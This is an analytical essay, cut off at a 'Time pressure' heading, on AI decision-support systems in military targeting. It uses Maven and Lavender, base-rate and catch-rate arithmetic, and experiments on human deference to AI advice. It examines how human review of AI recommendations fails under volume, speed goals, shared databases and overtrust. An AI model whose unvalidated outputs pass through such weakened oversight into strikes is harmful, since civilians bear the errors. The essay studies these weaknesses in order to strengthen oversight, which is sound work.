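# AI as a shortcut in military decisions, and the limits its reliability sets

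## How AI enters military decisions and what a shortcut means here

A decision support system is software that gathers data and recommends an action, which a person may accept or reject. Such systems date from the 1970s, and the early ones ran on decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift since then towards machine learning, in which developers train a system on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules. Armed forces now use these trained systems to find objects in images, merge reports from many sensors, rank possible targets, match weapons to them and draft plans. The US military's main platform of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. American forces used it heavily in their 2026 air campaign against Iran.

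A person usually has to approve what the software recommends, but this approval may be a weak safeguard when the person has only minutes to decide and the software has already supplied an answer. The reviewer can stop a machine error by checking the recommendation against other evidence, but if they simply accept it, the error goes through with human approval.

### The targeting cycle, and where AI acts in it

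The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each, taking into account the commander's objectives and the available forces. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff know about early enough to include in a plan, while dynamic targeting covers those that turn up too late for that and leaves less time for checking.

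Armed forces divide the targeting process in different ways. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several national doctrines into a four-phase cycle, but caution that real operations return to earlier phases and run phases at the same time.

Commanders begin the cycle by setting objectives for the attacks. AI can help them do this by forecasting what an enemy might do next. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, proposes using game-theory models and decision trees for these forecasts.

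Next, staff look for possible targets, check them, put them on a list and choose a means of attack. Most of the AI tools belong to this phase:

- Recognising objects. Computer-vision models scan satellite images and drone video for things such as vehicles. In Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, each detection appears on the analyst's screen inside a yellow box, and the analyst is supposed to validate the label.
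- Merging data. The software puts the detection on one map with radar tracks, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces.
- Ranking. Some systems sort the candidates, or score them by how likely each is to be a legitimate target.
- Estimating harm to civilians. This step is older than the AI. Stutz (2003), in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, describes a team in the Iraq war working out the likely injury to civilians before each strike and then choosing a weapon to reduce it. Palantir now offers a tool that searches the data for civilians near a target, and the user confirms or rejects each detection. One of its engineers stressed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that the AI informs the decision and does not make it.
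- Pairing weapons with targets. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them on time, distance and fuel.

Next, a commander approves the attack and a unit carries it out. In Maven, a user can order the strike from the same screen that showed the detection. In the last phase, staff assess the damage, and their findings feed the next round of planning. AI also helps with this assessment. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists Maven functions from merging intelligence to post-strike assessment, with different degrees of automation.

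Large language models, which developers train on text to answer questions, summarise and draft, can be used in all of these phases. A former technology chief for Maven, whom CSIS cites, described them taking in thousands of computer-vision detections, finding patterns over time and helping analysts to interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. An analyst can check a box that computer vision has drawn around a truck at a glance, but to check a summary of a thousand detections, the analyst would have to go back through a good part of them.

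Blanchard and Bruun point out that although force is used in the attack phase, the decision to use it can originate in any earlier phase. An officer who approves a strike therefore also approves a series of earlier judgments, such as that the target is a truck, that it belongs to the enemy, and that no civilians are near. Software may have supplied several of these judgments.

### Systems that recommend and weapons that attack

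Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. It doesn't need AI; some classifications include landmines. A decision support system has no weapon of its own. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, the attack can follow at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system leads to harm only if a person acts on it.

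The distinction between direct and indirect paths to harm depends on the operator exercising judgment. If the operator becomes what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver", the indirect path becomes nearly as direct as the other, even if the rules require human judgment. The type of tool also matters. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to another, and that debates should name the particular system. A face-matching program and a language model that drafts briefings fail in different ways, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

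### Maven, and why armed forces want it

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The project produced a platform called the Maven Smart System. By 2024, one US regional command was feeding it data from 179 sources, CSIS reports. Its language-model functions have run on Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. After a dispute over terms of use in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began replacing its products. But Defense One (2026) reported in March that military planners were still using them, including in the Middle East.

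James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of Maven Smart System users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Militaries want AI partly because they collect far more data than their people can look at. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the firm's imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that before such tools his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Militaries also want speed for its own sake. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that they want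 above all to shorten the time between identifying a target and acting against it.

Solving these problems could improve decisions, because an analyst who no longer spends the day collecting data has more time to question it. But commanders can also use the saved time for more targets, and the software doesn't determine which they choose. CSIS concludes that Maven speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its figures measure only volume and speed, not how many targets were correct. It cites more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, ten times what was possible before, and an unnamed official's estimate that language models add a further fivefold gain in speed.

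### Twenty people against two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through its Scarlet Dragon exercises, and is the source of the best-known figure for the labour the system saves. It reports that the corps, using Maven and a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had the benefit of more than 2,000 people. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history. CSIS repeats the comparison as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.

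The 2003 number is hard to reconcile with records from that war. In *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, a military press article from the time, Orban describes the cell as a "25-person team". The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air campaign, lists a total of 1,966 people in the Combined Air Operations Center on 21 March 2003. That headquarters ran the whole air war, including scheduled bombing, airspace control, refuelling and search and rescue. The "two thousand" therefore probably refers to everyone in the headquarters rather than the cell alone.

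Comparing 20 with 25 would be unfair in the other direction, because the 2003 cell had to work with other planners in the headquarters before any attack. The Scarlet Dragon count may also leave people out, because Probasco's team saw company engineers working alongside the soldiers. A fair ratio lies somewhere between the extremes, but none of these accounts gives it.

Probasco reports that the corps matched the 2003 staff's performance, but does not define "performance" or give accuracy figures beside the claim. The corps's exercises ranged from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 staff fought a real enemy. In 30 days, the 2003 headquarters logged 156 missions against time-sensitive targets (leaders, terrorists, weapons of mass destruction) and 686 against other fleeting targets, or about 28 missions a day in total. The comparison is decent evidence that a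 small staff with good software can move targets through the workflow quickly, but it doesn't show how often such a staff would strike the wrong target.

### Reliability, trust and two kinds of error

An AI system's reliability is how often it does a task correctly under stated conditions. A system that scans drone video for missile launchers might, for example, find nine in ten in clear desert daylight. That figure may not hold in other conditions. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed their algorithms getting worse as the weather changed and had to go back to the developers. For some uses, nobody has measured reliability at all. Defense One reported that an official at an AI company was concerned that the firm had never validated its model for compiling target lists.

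Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a "launcher" after a glance, although the system is known to confuse launchers with fuel trucks. If the strike destroys a fuel truck, the officer has made an error of commission by acting on wrong advice. An error of omission happens when people miss something because the machine raised no alert, as when a civilian-detection tool fails to mark a family beside the launcher and nobody looks for one.

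People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output when they should have followed it. For example, a crew might ignore a correct launcher warning because last week's was false. Probasco found plenty of early scepticism in the 18th Airborne, where one soldier said the technology did not work. Whether that counts as aversion depends on how good the algorithms were at the time. Later, the same community showed calibrated trust, or trust that matches how accurate the system is on the task at hand, by switching algorithms off when operators saw their accuracy drop.

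All of these judgments require comparing behaviour with a measure of accuracy. An officer who accepts 95 of 100 recommendations may be showing automation bias or sensibly using a very good system, and no one can tell which from the acceptance rate alone.

Institutions, like individuals, can rely too much on a system. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that organisations can make hasty or under-resourced decisions because they misunderstand what their AI can do.

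### Mental, procedural and strategic shortcuts

Critics who call AI a shortcut in military decisions may be describing how an operator thinks, how a unit's procedures work, or how a command measures success.

A shortcut here means accepting an AI's advice instead of checking it. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* argues that leaders under stress, fatigue and information overload already rely on rules of thumb, and that AI offers them "the perfect shortcut" by giving a quick, confident answer. It adds that officers may also accept the advice to protect themselves, since an officer who followed the most advanced tool available has a ready defence if things go wrong.

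Taking a procedural shortcut means skipping a verification step. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of a strike published by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, shows how this can happen even when no one is lazy. An analyst wants to check a machine translation of an intercepted text, but the duty translator is unavailable. The translated words "launching soon" trigger an emergency protocol, which leaves three minutes to review the evidence behind a risk score of seven out of ten, the threshold for treating a man as an enemy fighter. The analyst reviews only part of the evidence before confirming the score, and the command quickly signs off. Because the story is fictional, it isn't evidence of how often real units behave this way, but it illustrates two failures that need different remedies. Training might help an analyst who defers to a score, but it won't provide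 a translator or more time to an analyst who wants to check the evidence and can't.

A strategic shortcut is treating the speed and number of strikes as success. Air Force doctrine warned against this in 2021, because targeting that is cut off from the commander's objectives becomes "target servicing", the mere matching of available resources to targets. The temptation shows in how officials talk about Maven. In September 2026 Stanley credited it with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and called the result "data-centric warfare". Stanley then asked whether supply chains could sustain that pace for months, which is a fair question, but it concerns endurance rather than what the strikes had achieved. The number of targets struck doesn't show whether a given strike was useful, pointless, or a disaster such as the strike on a school in Minab during the same campaign.

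Goals for speed can also lead to the other two kinds of shortcut. Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped to reach 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. If a 20-person cell divided these decisions equally, with one person handling each, that person would have 72 seconds per decision.

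## What a human check adds: the reasoning and the arithmetic

A reviewer with 72 seconds per decision may still stop some errors. The number depends on how often the software is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer catches, and whether the reviewer has evidence the software lacked. The public figures on Maven that CSIS collected don't cover these factors, so arguments about human review mostly use invented numbers. Invented numbers are useful for working out what assumptions a promise of human oversight requires, though not for estimating how often real reviewers fail.

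### Base rates and precision

In an illustrative case, software screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1 percent are combatants, and flags 90 percent of the combatants and 1 percent of the civilians. That is 9,000 of the 10,000 combatants and 9,900 of the 990,000 civilians. More civilians than combatants are flagged, despite the low error rate for civilians, because there are far more civilians. The software's precision, the share of flagged people who are combatants, is 9,000 out of 18,900, or 48 percent.

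The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of the people screened who are combatants), h is the share of combatants that the software flags, and f is the share of civilians that it flags. In 2006, Schneier's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* quoted Floyd Rudmin applying the same three quantities to mass surveillance. People tend to neglect b, giving too much weight to the details of a case and too little to how common such cases are, as Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains.

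The US National Security Agency ran into this problem with Skynet, a program that searched phone records in Pakistan for terrorists. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the agency's slides gave a false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent if the program missed half of the terrorists. The agency had records on 55 million users, so that rate would flag about 99,000 innocent people. For even half of the flags to be right, the records would have to include nearly 200,000 terrorists. The 50 percent miss rate is itself very uncertain, because the agency tested the program on just seven known terrorists.

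The calculation assumes that the software screens a whole population and that nobody has other evidence. If soldiers use the same illustrative software on a group in which half the people are combatants, its precision rises to 99 percent. Precision measured in one place is therefore a poor guide to precision in another. An "error rate" of 10 percent is also ambiguous, because it could mean that one in ten flagged people is a civilian or that the software flags one in ten civilians. In the population of a million, an error rate of the second kind would put 99,000 civilians on the list beside the 9,000 combatants.

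Commanders can raise precision by setting a stricter threshold, but they then miss more real targets. In a hypothetical example from Wolf's legal article *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025), 99 percent of the people who show every feature the software looks for are real targets, but only half of the real targets show every feature.

Low precision is a reason to have human review. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the 9,900 wrong flags and reject no combatants, precision rises from 48 to 90 percent. But they have to examine all 18,900 flagged people, and 990 civilians stay on the list.

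### When a better machine makes a worse team

The catch rate is the share of the machine's wrong recommendations that the human reviewer stops. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 2 percent of them are wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 90 percent stops 18 of the 20 errors and lets 2 through. Developers then improve the software until only 1 percent of its nominations are wrong. The reviewer sees fewer mistakes, relaxes, and now stops only half of them. Of the 10 errors in the next 1,000 nominations, 5 get through, which is more than before the software improved.

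errors approved = nominations × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

By the same formula, when the machine's error rate halves, the team lets more errors through only if the reviewer's miss rate more than doubles, which in this example means a catch rate below 80 percent. It takes experiments to find out whether people relax that much.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs the minutes spent checking against the cost of an error that slips through. The chance of finding an error rises quickly in the first minutes and then more slowly:

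chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

V is the time spent checking, and κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one. As the machine improves, a reviewer who knows its true error rate will check less, by just enough to keep the rate of errors that get through constant. Better software therefore saves time but doesn't lower that rate until errors become so rare that checking is no longer worth the time.

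In Lijo's model, applied to the 1,000 nominations, the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90 to 80 percent when the machine's error rate halves, and 2 errors still get through. The catch rate would fall to 50 percent only if the reviewer believed the machine was wrong 0.4 percent of the time when the true figure is 1 percent. So it was reasonable for the reviewer to relax somewhat, and the damage comes from underestimating the new machine's error rate by a factor of two and a half.

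*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which workers divide limited effort between doing each task well and doing more tasks. Better AI improves joint performance if workers judge the AI accurately, but can reduce performance if they overrate it. Lijo also tested this idea on an AI reviewer that checked business briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it actually did, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs, up from none. This supports the reasoning but isn't evidence about officers.

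Even a reviewer with accurate beliefs may miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists have long studied this effect in people who search images for rare things such as tumours or weapons. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, but don't get worse at telling targets from other things.

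Checking a list of nominations for a rare mistake resembles these searches, but the size of the effect may not carry over. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and someone approving strikes seldom gets such prompt feedback. They also found signs of publication bias. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the misses, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms. A targeting cell could copy this method by planting known errors in the queue, though its reviewers might then reject more valid nominations.

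How carefully people check AI outputs also depends on pay and discipline. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the reward needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rare, because nearly all the effort goes into confirming correct outputs. They recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

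A higher volume of nominations can also cancel an improvement in accuracy, even if reviewers stay as careful as before. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Similarly, if 1 percent of 3,000 nominations were wrong and reviewers still caught 90 percent of the errors, 3 would get through instead of 2, so more people would be hit by mistake even though a smaller share of the strikes would be wrong.

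### Two checks on one database

Militaries often answer worries about a single reviewer by adding a second check. Suppose that each of two checks misses 10 percent of the wrong nominations. The chance that both miss the same one is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the checks are independent, the second still misses 10 percent of whatever got past the first, and together they miss 1 percent.

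Now suppose that both checkers consult the same database. Of 1,000 wrong nominations, 80 are wrong because of an outdated entry in it, and both checkers pass all 80. Each also misses 20 of the other 920 for unrelated reasons. Each checker alone still misses 100 in 1,000, so a test of either one would again show a 10 percent miss rate. But about 80 of the 100 errors that get past the first checker also get past the second. Together they miss about 8 percent, so the second check removes only about a fifth of the errors the first one missed, rather than the nine-tenths it would remove if their mistakes were independent.

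Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the same relationship with a correlation ρ (rho) between the two checkers' errors:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For two checks that each miss 10 percent, this comes to 1 percent plus ρ times 9 percent. The shared database corresponds to a ρ of about 0.78. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.25 between pairs of language models that judged the same factual claims. At that level, two such checks would both miss about 3.3 percent. That is three times the figure for independent checks but only a third of what one check misses, so a partly dependent second check is still worth having.

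Polling more models is less promising. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

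Adding more people to the check can also fail. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. The vote did worse because it amplifies whatever most of its members do, and most of them were wrong. Letting any one objection stop a strike would avoid this problem, but it would also block more strikes on valid targets.

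NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 is a case of shared-source error that involved no AI. The CIA had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav military supply directorate. A week later the CIA (1999) told its staff that the Defense Department's extensive process for checking targets had not caught the mistake. In testimony that July, CIA Director Tenet partly blamed databases that showed neither that the location given for the directorate was wrong nor where the embassy actually was (*CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, 1999). A stale database was also a factor at Minab in 2026.

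Shared evidence can also make a reviewer too confident. Suppose the odds that a building is military start out even, an AI reads a satellite image and puts them at 9 to 1, and an analyst who looks at the same image agrees. The odds are still 9 to 1, because both used the same image. Multiplying the two estimates gives 81 to 1, which would be right only if the AI and the analyst had used separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect. A later model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a more capable AI can reduce the accuracy of a person who makes this mistake. If the person trusts the AI fully, this can happen once they already hold more than half of its evidence.

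A reviewer adds most by applying a feature that the machine hasn't used, which Wolf distinguishes from asking whether the machine's data "look right". The feature must also be informative. In the disputed press account of Lavender, an Israeli system said to have rated Gaza's residents as possible militants, the operator only confirmed that the target was male, a check that can't protect any man the system flagged wrongly.

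### Minutes per target

The average review time is the reviewers' total working minutes divided by the number of targets. Ten reviewers on an eight-hour shift have 4,800 minutes. The illustrative table below combines these review times with Lijo's detection formula, on the assumptions that 2 percent of nominations are wrong and that finding an error takes five minutes on average.

| Targets per shift | Time per target | Catch rate | Wrong nominations | Approved in error |
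|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 minutes | over 99.9% | 2 | almost none |
| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 62% | 20 | about 8 |
| 10,000 | 29 seconds | 9% | 200 | about 182 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 targets multiplies the approved errors by more than twenty, even with the same software and reviewers. The commander's choice of tempo determines how thoroughly each target is reviewed. Press reports on Lavender put the average review at 20 seconds, a figure repeated in TechFinitive's *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*. Under the table's assumptions, a review of that length would catch 6 percent of errors.

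The result depends heavily on the five minutes it takes to find an error. If finding one takes ten seconds, because the reviewer only has to see that a "truck" is a shed, then a reviewer with 29 seconds per target catches 94 percent of errors. Making outputs easier to check can therefore help as much as adding staff. But more time does not help a reviewer whose only source is a wrong database.

The table also assumes that every target gets equal time, which is rarely the best way to use reviewers. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) divides limited human effort among cases, with none going to those where the algorithm alone is good enough. Suppose that 18 of the 20 errors in the middle row fall among 200 nominations that the software marks as doubtful. If the reviewers check only those 200, they have 24 minutes for each and miss almost none of the 18 errors. The 2 errors among the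 other 800 get through, so the total missed falls from about 8 to about 2 with the same staff. This works only if the software marks the right nominations as doubtful, and a stale database entry may well produce a wrong nomination with high confidence.

### The triage trap

All of these calculations start from a list that a person or a system has already drawn up. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that AI may determine which options reach a commander at all. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software shows a single "best" target, and the commander never sees the others.

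People can be trained to be sceptical of a recommendation and still not know what is missing from the screen. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require systems to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or uncertainty, even when this takes longer.

The base-rate example supports part of the argument. The software failed to flag 1,000 combatants, and checking the 18,900 flagged people, however carefully, would not find them. But the two problems are less distinct than Talbert suggests, because researchers already count errors of omission as a form of automation bias. Talbert adds the case in which the operator could not have looked elsewhere.

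Showing that AI narrows the choice also requires comparing what it hides with what a human staff would have overlooked, and Talbert doesn't make that comparison. Human staffs filter too. An analyst who would need 85 years to look through one day's satellite imagery leaves out nearly all of it. Talbert offers an anecdote from a training exercise in which an AI watching hotel cameras lost a role-player who left by a side exit with a lowered head. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised the person's walk. Talbert reasonably takes this as a warning about hidden options, but the analyst could correct the mistake because the footage was still available. Keeping low-ranked material easy to reach may help as much as showing more options by default.

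Showing more options leaves less time to review each one. If each of 1,000 nominations came with two alternatives, the 4.8 minutes for each nomination would allow only 1.6 minutes per option. Talbert accepts that such measures have drawbacks and would reserve them for irreversible decisions. Talbert also proposes separating the person who finds a target from the one who authorises the strike, and hiding the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. Hiding the score should make the analyst's judgment more independent. Separating the two people helps less if both consult the same records.

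### When deferring to the machine is rational

People can be right not to check a machine's output, or to check it and still defer to it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle of climb, and manual corrections make a crash more likely, so the Navy instructs pilots in its manual to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while they monitor the launch.

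Human reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer stops 5 of them but also rejects 30 of the 990 correct ones. The review helps only if approving a wrong recommendation is more than six times as bad as rejecting a right one. Most people would say it is for a planned strike on a building in a city. But when a ship is under missile attack, rejecting a correct warning could lead to the ship being sunk, and Talbert agrees that machines may have to act faster than people in that situation.

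Research outside the military gives some support to deference. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human–AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI alone. Kong and colleagues studied 643 people answering multiple-choice questions and found that AI help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. But people gave the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have, and the stronger of the two models would have done better without them. In the same framework, a person who weighs all the evidence correctly never makes the team worse. People may not weigh it correctly, however, and in that case some distrust of the AI can protect them from counting shared evidence twice.

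Lijo's model gives a threshold for when checking stops being worthwhile:

threshold error rate = κ / (c − R)

Here c is the minutes of work lost to an error that escapes, and R is the minutes needed to repair one that the reviewer catches. In an office where it takes five minutes to find an error, ten to repair it and 600 to deal with one that escapes, checking is worthwhile only while the machine is wrong more than 0.85 percent of the time. A wrongful death is hard to express in minutes of work, but if c were even 100,000, the threshold would fall to one error in 20,000, and proving that a system is that good would take a very large test. Lijo also finds that overrating a machine leads to greater losses than underrating it by the same factor.

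Deferring to the computer makes sense for a carrier launch because each launch is nearly the same, the Navy can count the failures, and no opponent is trying to fool the computer. Identifying a target usually has none of these advantages. But one decision can contain both kinds of task. An officer may sensibly accept the software's calculation of a bomb's blast radius and still send someone to check whether the building has changed hands since the last photograph.

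## Experiments on people: who defers to AI, and when

The catch rates in those calculations were invented. To measure how people respond to advice, researchers give them a task, show them advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they follow it. Few of these experiments involve soldiers. The headline rates of deference range from 0.2 percent to about two-thirds, partly because the experiments use different tasks and ways of counting.

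### Spotting enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. Participants learned to tell the two apart by features such as the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit, then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more. The last five were harder, with some features completely hidden.

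After each first answer, participants usually saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn expected that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, those who know a little would overrate it, and those who know a lot would have learned its limits. The results fit this prediction. The chance that someone changed their answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people at the bottom of an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, peaked at 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent at the top.

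These percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the peak alone doesn't measure over-reliance. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased, which is better evidence of calibration.

Skill at the task mattered about as much as background in AI. People who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 2.5. People who are close to guessing lose little by taking advice, so this experiment is better evidence of how the public treats AI advice than of how trained analysts would.

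### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

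Cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). But these totals appear to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Kahn and colleagues also modelled only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI. In that model the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. By both measures, civilians were a little over twice as likely to be misled.

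Even the higher rates include people whose first answer already matched the wrong advice, so they had nothing to change. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. If they did equally well in the timed rounds, about 11 percent of cadets and 35 percent of civilians switched to the wrong answer when the AI contradicted their correct one. Cadets would have caught roughly 69 percent of the AI's errors and civilians 34 percent. They would have missed most of the rest because they had made the same mistake unaided, not because the AI changed their minds. The timed rounds were harder than the practice, so the true catch rates were probably lower.

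Kahn and colleagues also coded about 45 percent of trials in both groups as algorithm aversion, and concluded that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. That figure seems too high, because the AI was right in only about half of the trials, and people would have had to reject nearly nine in ten of its correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes everyone who kept their first answer, even those who were already right and agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

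The cadets' lower rate of automation bias seems better supported, but military training may not be the cause. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI tools. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 the course director emailed. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training made the difference.

Neither group responded very differently to an AI than to a human analyst. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found the same among people who had worked with their adviser for much longer. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then faced a dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 49 percent of those with a robot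 and 48 percent of those with a human changed their answer. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead.

The dilemma has no right answer, so it can't measure over-reliance. The study also had no group of cadets without advice, so it can't show how many would have changed their minds anyway. But the result suggests that some of what looks like deference to AI is the ordinary influence of an adviser, which might remain if a human analyst replaced the software.

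### Random advice about drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had people make decisions after the evidence was removed. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and urged them to take the task seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

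When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time in the first experiment, with 135 students, and 67.3 percent in the second, with 423 people online. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer. Accuracy fell from 72.1 percent for first answers to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second. UC Merced's summary, *Study* (2024), rounds this to a fall from about 70 to about 50 percent, but doesn't mention that it applies only when the robot disagreed. The robot agreed in half of the rounds, so accuracy over the whole task would have fallen about half as much.

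Participants could not tell that the advice was worthless, because nobody told them whether their answers were right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Those who reversed their first answer had also been less sure of it than those who kept theirs. It is reasonable to change one's mind when one's memory is fading and a partner seems more capable. The mistake was to think the robot capable without evidence, even though it had said that it could be wrong. An officer who uses a language model to compile target lists could make the same mistake if nobody has validated the model for that purpose.

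The robot's appearance made little difference, since even a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box changed people's minds in 65 percent of disagreements. Participants were more willing to give up a judgment that the people in the picture were enemies than a judgment that they were civilians. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to hold fire may therefore sway people more easily than bad advice to attack.

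### Time pressure

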